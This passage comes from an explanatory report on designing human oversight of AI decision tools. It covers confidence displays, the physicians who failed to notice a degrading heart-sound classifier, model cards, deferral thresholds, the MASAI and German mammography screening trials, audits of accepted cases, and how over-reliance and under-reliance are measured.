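| Single forecast | 12 | Impossible without knowing the usual error |
| Interval | 8 to 16 | Assume the shape of the curve and calculate |
| Frequencies | "14 nurses would be too few on 16 of 100 shifts like this, and 15 on 7 of 100" | Find the first number that falls short on 10 or fewer |
| Dot plot | 20 dots along a scale, each standing for 1 chance in 20 | Find the first number with two or fewer dots above it |

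Staffing to the upper end of the interval would mean 16 nurses, and staffing to the middle would mean 12. Neither is right for these costs. The frequency statement and the dot plot let the person deciding count instead of calculate. In the dot plot, three dots lie above 14 and one above 15.

Some evidence supports stating uncertainty as a frequency. In a skin-cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, cited by Rollwagen and colleagues, frequencies helped people adjust their reliance more appropriately and reduced the influence of their first opinion, though results varied with age and familiarity with statistics. The nurse-scheduling study tested only intervals, so it doesn't show whether the same planners would have read frequencies or dots correctly. The argument for dot plots here is that they answer the planner's question directly, and a hospital should test that on its own staff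 before relying on it.

### Choosing a display

For a yes-or-no decision where the severity of each kind of error is known, the designer's best starting point is to show the probability of the harmful outcome next to the decision threshold. This recommendation rests mainly on decision theory. It requires probabilities that are accurate near the threshold and a user who can act on them. If the severity of errors differs between cases, the overseer should be able to change the threshold.

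When there are many possible answers, good experimental evidence suggests that a list that grows as the model becomes less certain works better than a list of fixed length. Adding probabilities to the list seems sensible, though Cresswell and colleagues didn't test this in their experiment. Dangerous conditions such as melanoma should have their own, lower threshold for being included in the list.

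Before adding hedges, a developer should compare the error rate of hedged answers with that of all answers. If the two are close, the hedges will mostly discourage people from accepting good answers. Describing exactly what the system did is safer, because it lets people check the answer themselves and doesn't depend on the system detecting its own errors.

The designer also has to decide when to show the system's confidence. Asking overseers for their own judgement first records an opinion that the system's output on the current case hasn't influenced. It doesn't protect later judgements, since Li and colleagues' participants always answered before they saw the AI's prediction and their confidence still shifted over time. Prompt feedback helps when the right answer becomes known soon enough.

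For forecasts, Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing static bands with simpler signals, such as a written warning when uncertainty passes a set level, and showing more detail only on request. They also suggest including worked examples and a concrete response, such as scheduling a spare nurse. People can easily follow a suggested response without thinking, so the display should also give the reason for it. Before release, the developer can ask a few future users which day on the display is the most uncertain. The display isn't ready if they point to the peak of the band.

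## Telling overseers what validation found

The displays compared so far show how sure a system is about one case. A developer can also report how the system did in validation, either as an average or as an account of where it does well and badly. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to include such results in their instructions for use. It is less clear whether the results help overseers do a better job, and the most direct recent experiment, published in November 2026, is discouraging.

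### Physicians with a failing heart-sound classifier

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI classifier. They told everyone that the classifier had learned from 8,425 recordings of 1,500 people aged 21 or under. They also said that in validation it had reached 96% accuracy, 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity. (Specificity is the share of normal recordings that it correctly calls normal.)

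The researchers had edited the advice by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the recordings in each set of ten were abnormal. In the last set, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. In the first set, they would have done better by accepting all the advice. In the later sets, they did better than the classifier, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes, but they did worse than people without any advice. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the classifier had got worse. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

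Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to counter automation bias by making people weigh the evidence first. It didn't help. In the last set, where all the advice was wrong, these participants' final score was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and a wide spread of scores, that gap could be chance (a rough calculation from the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.09), so it is weak evidence that forcing did harm. But the first answers in the forcing group had stayed about as accurate throughout, which means that participants were changing right answers to match the wrong advice.

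A little arithmetic suggests why so few people noticed. The trials did not include feedback on which answers were right, so the main clue was how often the classifier disagreed with the listener. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of recordings, the classifier is right on a share *r*, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on a share

0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 0.2 + 0.6*r*.

Agreement drops from about 7 recordings in 10 when *r* is 0.9 to between 5 and 6 when *r* is 0.6, and to 5 when *r* is 0.5. One or two extra disagreements in ten recordings could easily be due to chance.

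Disagreements with the classifier could also be the doctor's own mistakes, and the classifier's stated accuracy makes this look likely. If the classifier is right 96% of the time and the doctor 80%, only the classifier will be right on 0.96 × 0.2 = 19.2% of recordings, and only the doctor on 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2%. The classifier will therefore be right in six disagreements out of seven, and the doctor should defer to it. Once the classifier's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the doctor is right in four disagreements out of five, and deferring usually replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

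Participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the classifier, although those answers got no worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the reported 96% may have led physicians to question their own judgement rather than the AI. This remains untested because every participant received the figure, and the researchers call these findings exploratory.

Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge other limits too. Participants worked in a quiet room on one isolated task, with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The classifier got worse quickly and in the same order for everyone, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. The drop to zero accuracy coincided with the mismatched pictures, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Experience made no difference to the results. The researchers expect that fatigue and time pressure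 would make the task harder on a real ward. They want hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, to share the job of detecting malfunctions.

### Does a stated accuracy change what people do?

An earlier series of experiments did include people who received no accuracy figure, though the participants were lay people and the task was trivial. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each participant made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the stated figure.

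People who heard 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's answer more often than people who heard 60%, 70% or nothing. After 20 predictions, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated figure still had an effect after that, but it accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from 6.1%. In a second experiment, where the screen showed that the model had been right only 55% of the time, it no longer made a detectable difference whether people had heard 60% or 90%. (A third experiment, with stated figures of 50% and 90%, did find a lasting effect.)

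This gives some hope that experience can correct an out-of-date validation result, if somebody measures performance and shows it to the overseer. The participants in the dating experiments had a feedback screen, but the physicians in the heart-sound study didn't.

Feedback on a few cases gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. A model that gets 16 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same dating task and found that people relied heavily on observed accuracy despite the small number of trials. Stated and observed accuracy each influenced whether people followed a prediction more than the model's confidence in that prediction did. People could therefore overlook a warning about the case at hand because the system has a good reputation.

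Reporting even a bad result may increase trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, found that people trusted a model more when told its accuracy was 50% than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the figure as a frequency almost removed this effect. Yin and colleagues found no similar rise when the stated accuracy was 60% or 70%, so the effect may depend on the task or the wording.

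These experiments mostly measured how often people followed the model rather than whether they followed it in the right cases. An overseer can use an overall accuracy figure to decide whether to accept more or fewer outputs, but not to choose which ones to reject.

### What 96% accuracy leaves out

The heart-sound figures have another weakness, which a reader can find with one equation. If a share *p* of recordings is abnormal, a classifier with 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity has an overall accuracy of

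0.97*p* + 0.89(1 − *p*) = 0.89 + 0.08*p*.

For this to equal 96%, *p* must be 0.875. So if all three figures came from the same test, about seven in eight recordings were abnormal, though the figures are rounded and the share could have been as low as three quarters. Few clinics see such a high share. The table shows how the same classifier's results change as the share changes.

| Share of recordings that are abnormal | Overall accuracy | "Abnormal" results that are right | "Normal" results that are right |
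|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5%, implied by the stated figures | 96% | 98% | 81% |
| 50%, as in the experiment | 93% | 90% | 97% |
| 5%, as in a screening clinic | 89% | 32% | 99.8% |

Suppose the screening clinic sees 2,000 people, of whom 100 have an abnormal heart sound. The classifier catches 97 of them and misses 3. It also flags 11% of the 1,900 healthy people, which is 209. The doctor therefore gets 306 "abnormal" results, of which about one in three is right. A "normal" result is almost always right. As with the sepsis model, overall accuracy is misleading, since calling everyone normal would be 95% accurate.

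A doctor could work this out from the sensitivity and specificity, but probably won't. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is. When asked how likely a patient with a positive test is to have the disease, physicians have mistakenly given the test's sensitivity. Here they would answer 97% instead of 32%. Other researchers have proposed using whole numbers of patients, like the 97 out of 306 above, to reduce this mistake. Readers must still do some mental arithmetic with these numbers, as von Felten and colleagues point out, so the developer or the hospital should calculate the probability for the local patients and print it.

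The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new clinic. That assumption would be risky for adults, because this classifier was trained only on data from people aged 21 or under.

### Telling people where the system errs

An overseer who knows which cases a system gets wrong can treat those cases differently. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this on 225 online workers. Each worker spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. A third of them did this alone, and another third had advice from an AI system that was supposedly 90% accurate. The rest had the same advice and, on certain cases, a sentence about how well the system did on cases of that type.

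The researchers fixed the advice in advance so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. For the reviews, the weak groups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. Someone who accepted all the advice would get 22 of 30 right. Someone who accepted it on the ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten weak ones would get 19 + 3 + 4 = 26. A person told only the average accuracy couldn't make that gain, because they wouldn't know which ten to reverse.

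In practice, people got only part of the benefit. On the reviews and the birds, people given the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. They were not significantly more accurate on the satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate without help. To isolate the effect of the descriptions, the experiment also included people who had the AI's advice without them. People given the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than this group on any task. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

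The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers that the AI system usually confused. People given only the AI's advice did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and adding the descriptions made up for that loss. With the reviews, people did no better on the two groups where the AI was weak. The improvement came from ordinary reviews, where they followed the AI more. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do when they learned that the system was probably wrong.

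A description of a model's errors seems more useful when it points to the likely answer. "The model confuses these two birds" does this, while "The model is 20% accurate for this type of review" leaves the reader to work out that the opposite answer is right four times in five. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be short, give the user something to act on, and cover only common or serious errors. The descriptions they tested had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the system or found it helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have missed any benefit.

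### Teaching failure patterns before people start

Adding a note to each case the system handles poorly works only if software can recognise those cases. The alternative is onboarding, in which people learn the system's failure patterns before they use it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for these patterns and used a language model to describe them. The lessons improved people's accuracy with an image-recognition model but didn't help people who answered exam questions with the language model GPT-3.5-turbo.

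Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They first asked whether there was anything worth teaching, and used two measures for a group of similar questions:

- coverage = the model's errors in the group / all its errors
- error ratio = the model's errors in the group / its right answers in the group

A group counted as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which covered 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11%, so a user who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89%. Both models are old, and two are too few to establish a trend, but overseers may well learn less from a list of weak topics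 as systems improve.

The automated descriptions were a bigger problem. Stringham and colleagues scored how closely the descriptions matched the known weak groups on a scale from 1 to 5. Descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged above 3.25, a level at which they often left out something important. Simply giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common often produced descriptions that scored closer to 4.

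Stringham and colleagues also questioned the earlier use of accuracy to measure success. A person who learns that a model is bad at statistics may still be unable to answer a statistics question, so the lesson won't raise their accuracy. In a new study with the earlier lessons and questions, 20 people therefore judged only whether to use the model on each of 20 exam questions, before and after the lesson. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large.

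The gain was uneven. On questions of general fact, the share of correct judgements rose from 13% to 87%, but on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions outside their scope, so a vague description can make judgements worse. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone answered the same questions twice and there was no control group without a lesson. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. In a pilot with paid online workers, the researchers trusted only two of six to have understood the task.

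As with low-confidence cases, predicting a failure helps only if the overseer has a better way to handle the case, such as ordering another test or asking a colleague.

### What model cards contain

Validation results reach users mostly through documents. The best-known format is the model card, which Google researchers proposed in 2019. It is a short structured description of a model's training, evaluation, intended uses and limitations. A card could in principle contain all the information recommended in this section.

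Most model cards fall far short of this. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a card, though they accounted for 90% of downloads. The table shows how often the cards included each section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
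|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |

Developers wrote most about how they had built the model and least about what users need to know to judge its outputs. Evaluation sections, where present, tended to report averages over a whole test set, which can hide poor performance on some subgroups. These counts are four years old, but a newer and much smaller study, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), suggests a similar pattern. It compared ten cards with 43 requirements, mostly from guidelines on AI ethics. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, but few explained what makes a model's accuracy go up or down, or how anyone would keep checking it after release.

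Liang and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on the effect of model cards. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in one batch then rose by 29%, with no significant change in a comparison group. The other 26 models showed no clear effect, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. Downloads are a poor measure of a card's usefulness for oversight, because a useful card can reduce them, for example when a hospital learns from it that a model is wrong for its patients.

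Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tried to make model cards easier to use. In *Interactive Model Cards*, they designed a version that lets readers test their own sentences and see results for subgroups they choose. They interviewed 30 people, including analysts with no training in machine learning. One expert said ordinary cards look "a lot more like a summary of an academic paper". The interviews produced sensible design advice, such as adding warnings and explaining jargon, but didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision.

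### Evaluation Cards and clinical fact labels

*Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 project, starts from published test scores instead of asking developers to fill in another form. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine information about the model, the benchmark and the test run, and attach four signals to the scores:

- whether the published settings are complete enough for someone else to repeat the test
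- how much of the expected documentation exists
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the result
- whether differences in set-up make two scores hard to compare

A summary view presents the signals in plain language for readers without technical training and includes a note on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

The project covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the maximum answer length, is missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The median benchmark has 10.7% of the expected documentation, partly because the software had a matching description to draw on for only a third of the benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, the results come from a single party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed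 by more than the project's 5% threshold.

This should make a buyer more careful with a published score. It is less useful to the person reviewing outputs, because benchmark results seldom describe the cases that person's workplace handles. There is also no evidence yet that the cards improve decisions. The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed were generally positive, and one praised the time saved, but systematic usability tests have not yet been done.

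A clinical fact label condenses the documentation into a page for a doctor to read before using a tool. The label for the heart-sound classifier at the screening clinic might contain these entries, the last two of which are invented.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Use | Sorting recordings into normal and abnormal. Not for rhythm disturbances |
| Learned from | Recordings of people aged 21 or under. Do not use for adults |
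| What to expect here | Of 2,000 patients, about 306 "abnormal" results, of which about 97 are right. About 3 abnormal hearts missed |
| Known weak spot | Often calls a recording abnormal when there is talking in the background. Record again in a quiet room |
| Last check | March, on 400 local recordings. Report suspected errors to the clinical safety officer |

This label replaces the 96% average with a figure for the clinic's own patients and lists an action to take for the system's weak spot. The date matters because the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had no way to know that their validation result had expired. It is unknown whether such a label would have helped them, but a hospital could test this fairly cheaply. It could give the label to half its doctors and only the average to the rest, mix some known errors into the outputs, and count how many right and wrong results each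 group rejects.

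## Sending uncertain cases to people

A confidence score or a fact label helps only if the overseer interprets it correctly, and the people in many of these experiments didn't. Deferral avoids this problem. The software compares its own confidence with a threshold, decides the cases above it and passes the rest to a person, who doesn't have to interpret a number. (When a system simply declines to answer, whatever happens next, researchers call it abstention.)

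### Setting the threshold

A developer sets up deferral in four steps.

1. Score each case by how confident the system is in its answer.
2. Use past cases with known answers to choose a threshold.
3. Let the system decide the cases above the threshold and pass the others to people.
4. Check the accuracy of both streams, meaning the system's on the cases it keeps and people's on the cases they receive.

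The scores don't have to be calibrated, as long as they rank the cases well.

The risk-coverage curve shows the system's coverage and risk at each threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, and risk is its error rate on those cases. For example, a system that decides 1,000 cases itself and gets 900 right has a risk of 10%.

| Coverage | Cases the system decides | Errors among them | Risk |
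|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If the scores contained no information about errors, the risk would be about 10% at every level of coverage.

At 80% coverage, the system gets 760 of its 800 cases right. It would have got 140 of the other 200 right, or 70%, for a total of 900. If people get 85% of those 200 right, the total rises to 760 + 170 = 930. If they get only 65% right, it falls to 760 + 130 = 890. Deferral therefore improves accuracy only if people get more than 70% of these 200 cases right. Testing them on a random sample of all cases won't show whether they can, because people often struggle with the same cases as the system.

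The curve also shows the benefit of lowering coverage. Going from 80% to 50% would send people another 300 cases, of which the system gets 90% right. If people got 95% of them right, they would prevent 15 errors, or one for every 20 reviews. The first 200 deferrals take fewer than seven reviews per error prevented.

### Choosing cases by who is more likely to be right

A confidence threshold does not account for the mistakes people make. Suppose the 200 uncertain cases are of two kinds, 100 of each, and the system is right on 70% of both. People get 90% of the first kind right and 50% of the second. Sending all 200 to people gives 140 right answers, the same as sending none. Sending only the first kind gives 90 + 70 = 160.

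In learning to defer, developers train software to make this distinction. It passes on a case *x* when

P(person right | *x*) > P(system right | *x*).

This rule may defer a case even when the system is fairly confident, if the person is more likely to be right. To learn the rule, the software needs both people's answers and the correct answers for many past cases. The learned rules tested in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* required 8,000 labels from each expert for a set of skin images and 50,000 for a set of everyday photographs.

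The paper's own method, based on conformal prediction, used 840 and 1,500. If the prediction set contains a single label, the system decides. If it contains several, the system looks up each expert's past cases where both the expert's answer and the truth were among those labels, and picks the expert with the highest accuracy on them. Suppose the set contains mole and melanoma. One doctor is right 85% of the time overall but 70% on this pair, and another is right 75% overall but 90% on this pair. The system sends the case to the second doctor.

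When labels were scarce, this method beat the learned rules while using 8.7% as many labels per expert, though learned rules can work better with more data. All nine skin experts were simulated, and the software chose between them using only 140 labels per expert across seven conditions. If those labels were spread evenly, at most 40 would concern any one pair of conditions. The measured accuracy of an expert who is right 80% of the time would then have a standard error of at least 6 percentage points, so the software could easily pick the worse of two similar experts.

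The coverage guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. When a prediction set has a single label, the system decides the case alone, and it can be wrong on these cases more often than the stated error rate.

Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, choose several experts for each case and combine their answers. Their method needs each expert's first answer and a record of how often that expert gives each label for each true label. It also assumes that experts make independent errors. If three experts are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they always make the same mistakes. Paat and Shen tested the method in simulations using labels that people had given to photographs, so no experts worked with the system.

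All these rules depend on past performance. When a new doctor joins, a learned rule usually needs retraining, while the conformal methods need only a record of that doctor's answers. Neither approach accounts for a doctor who has become less accurate since the record was made, unless someone updates the record.

A change in the mix of cases can increase either people's workload or the system's error rate. Suppose the number of uncertain cases per 1,000 doubles to 400. With a fixed threshold, people get twice as much work. If the hospital still defers only 200, the system decides 600 confident cases and 200 uncertain ones. If it is still right on 95% of the confident cases and 70% of the uncertain ones, it gets 570 + 140 = 710 of those 800 right, and its error rate rises from 5% to 11%.

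Noorani and colleagues designed a system that revises an expert's list of possible answers. Developers set one limit on how often it may remove a correct answer that the expert listed, and another on how often it may fail to add one that the expert missed. This protects good human judgement but saves no labour, because the cases aren't divided and the expert works on every one.

### Screening trials that allocate reading by score

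The best field evidence comes from breast cancer screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, although the vast majority of women screened don't have cancer and many countries are short of radiologists.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. Radiologists decided whether to recall each woman for further tests.

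*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
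| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, because they show what screening failed to catch. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading passed because the upper limit was below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). The firmer results are that radiologists in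 the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers at screening.

The trial can't show how much of the extra detection came from allocating the readings and how much from the marks on the images. Some of the additional cancers were in situ (68 against 45), meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue, and a few of these might never have caused harm. All the readings took place at one centre, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

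MASAI's score measured the risk of cancer, not the software's uncertainty. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reported what radiologists found at each risk level among about 80,000 of the women in the trial.

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
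| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Risk and uncertainty largely coincide here because cancer is rare. A yes-or-no question is most uncertain at a probability of 50%, and even among the 490 examinations flagged as highest risk, only 28% led to a cancer diagnosis. If some examinations had a 95% chance of showing cancer, a risk rule would give them a second reader, but an uncertainty rule wouldn't. A risk score also offers little protection against unfamiliar images, since an image unlike any in the training data might get a low score.

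A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), came closer to deferral by uncertainty. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged an examination as normal only with high confidence. If it classified an examination as suspicious with high confidence but the radiologist had judged it clear, it prompted the radiologist to look again. It left all other examinations unmarked.

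Two radiologists still read every examination, but they spent less time on those tagged normal, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for unmarked ones. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalls were slightly less frequent with the software. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

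An earlier simulation, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same approach on past examinations. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the software alone caught 84.6% of cancers, a single radiologist 87.2% and the combination 89.8%. The combination also raised fewer false alarms than either alone. The simulation included only cancers found in the original screening, so its results exclude those that both the radiologists and the software would have missed.

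Every woman in MASAI and the German study had her mammogram read by at least one person. Estimates of what would happen if some women had no human reading come from models or old records. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used 122,969 Norwegian examinations with risk scores from 1 to 10. Double reading of every examination had found cancer in 61 per 10,000. If radiologists had skipped the examinations with scores of 1 to 5, they would have done half the reading and found cancer in about 60 per 10,000. If they had read only those with a score of 10, they would have found it in about 53.

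A hospital can also send an uncertain case for a better test instead of to another reader. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a Swedish trial of 1,315 women with a clear mammogram but a high AI risk score. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women offered an MRI scan had either an interval cancer, an invasive cancer over 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 of the other women. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 3 women against 17. MRI helped these women, but the trial didn't test whether the AI score selected them better than another method would have.

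England began a trial in November that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial has no results yet.

### What a queue of hard cases does to reviewers

People who see only deferred cases can lose their sense of how common a condition is. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 old mammograms. Half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, but the radiologists weren't told the proportion. They caught 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% in the original screening, but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98% originally. The three radiologists also had no earlier images or patient histories, so the high share of cancers may not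 explain the whole difference.

Some of this shift is reasonable. Suppose a sign is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a woman with the sign has a 9% chance of having it. Her chance is 61% on a list where 1 in 14 has cancer, as among the women who scored 10 in MASAI, and 95% on a list where half do. Reviewers make mistakes when they judge one list by the standards of another, for instance when they return to ordinary screening after a week of deferred cases.

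A hospital should therefore tell reviewers how common the condition is on each list. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores for this reason, hoping to make them more likely to recall high-risk women and less likely to recall low-risk ones. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms of the trial, so the scores didn't seem to cause many needless recalls.

Deferral also leaves reviewers with the cases that take longer to read. In the German study, radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations it tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, which it wasn't confident were normal. Removing the tagged examinations would have cut their caseload by 59% but their reading time by only 46%.

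Fatigue could easily cancel the benefit of deferral. In the example with 1,000 cases, the gain of 30 right answers disappears if reviewers' accuracy falls from 85% to 70% by the end of a long shift. Some versions of learning to defer limit how many cases each person receives, but then the extra cases have to wait or the system has to decide them. (Reviewers may also lose skill over the years, which is a matter for monitoring after release.)

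### Random audits of the cases the system keeps

In the same example, 40 of the system's 100 errors are among the 800 cases it decides itself. Reviewers never see those cases, so even good reviewers can't catch these errors. Errors that a model repeats with high confidence are especially likely to escape review.

In the German study, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists didn't see the tags, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. The groups weren't randomised, and a rough calculation gives a *p*-value of about 0.05, so the difference may not be real. But a radiologist who sees the word "normal" and reads faster might well miss more.

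An audit should therefore hide the system's answer. The hospital picks accepted cases at random and mixes them, unmarked, with the deferred ones. Seeing these ordinary cases also helps reviewers a little in judging the base rate.

The size of the audit depends on what the hospital wants to claim. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 audited cases without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. If the hospital expects some errors, it can estimate their rate instead. To measure a rate *p* to within *d* either way, it needs about

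*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

cases. For a rate near 5%, measured to within 2 percentage points, that is 456. A system that accepts 800 cases a week could spread the audit over ten weeks, at about 46 cases a week.

Audits require many cases when errors are very rare. The 20 cancers in the German AI group amount to 1 in about 7,700 tagged examinations. To show that the rate was below 1 in 5,000, a hospital would need to audit 15,000 cases and find no cancers. At a true rate of 1 in 7,700, an audit of that size would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one. For screening, looking up later diagnoses in a cancer registry is more practical. That covers every woman, but the results take years.

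When the system is nearly always right, most disagreements between it and the auditors will be the auditors' mistakes, as with the heart-sound classifier. A second expert or a better test has to settle each disagreement before anyone counts it as a system error.

A random audit will also include few cases from small groups of patients. The hospital should audit more cases from these groups, then weight the results by each group's share of accepted cases when it calculates the overall rate.

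## Testing the person and the system together

An organisation can validate its system, calibrate the probabilities and design a good display, and still make worse decisions than the system would have made alone. Suppose a system makes 200 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. An overseer reviews them all and overturns 12 of the wrong ones, but also 18 of the right ones, so 26 of the final decisions are wrong.

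| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 162 | 8 | 170 |
| Overseer overturns | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

In a hypothetical set of 200 decisions, an AI system gets 180 right. Its overseer corrects 12 of the 20 errors but also overturns 18 correct decisions. The organisation could truthfully report that its overseer catches 60% of errors, but only 162 + 12 = 174 of the final decisions are right, so accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%. Validating the system again wouldn't reveal this, because its error rate is the same whoever reviews its outputs. The organisation also needs to validate the oversight by measuring the accuracy of the decisions that the person and the system produce together.

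Review can reduce harm even when it lowers accuracy. The overseer prevents 12 errors and adds 18, so the review reduces harm if a prevented error is more than one and a half times as harmful as an added one. That could easily be true when the prevented errors are missed melanomas and the added ones are needless tissue samples. But the organisation can't work this out from the 60% alone, because it needs to know both numbers.

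### Measuring reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the example, the overseer accepted 8 of 20 incorrect recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 40%, and rejected 18 of 180 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. Appropriate reliance requires both rates to be low, because an overseer could bring either one to zero by accepting everything or rejecting everything. The agreement rate, here 170/200 = 85%, doesn't show appropriate reliance either, since an overseer who overturned 30 recommendations at random would have the same rate.

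How good the overseer has to be depends on the system. If a system is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, and the overseer overturns a share *C* of its wrong recommendations and a share *F* of its right ones, the review raises accuracy only when

*C* / *F* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

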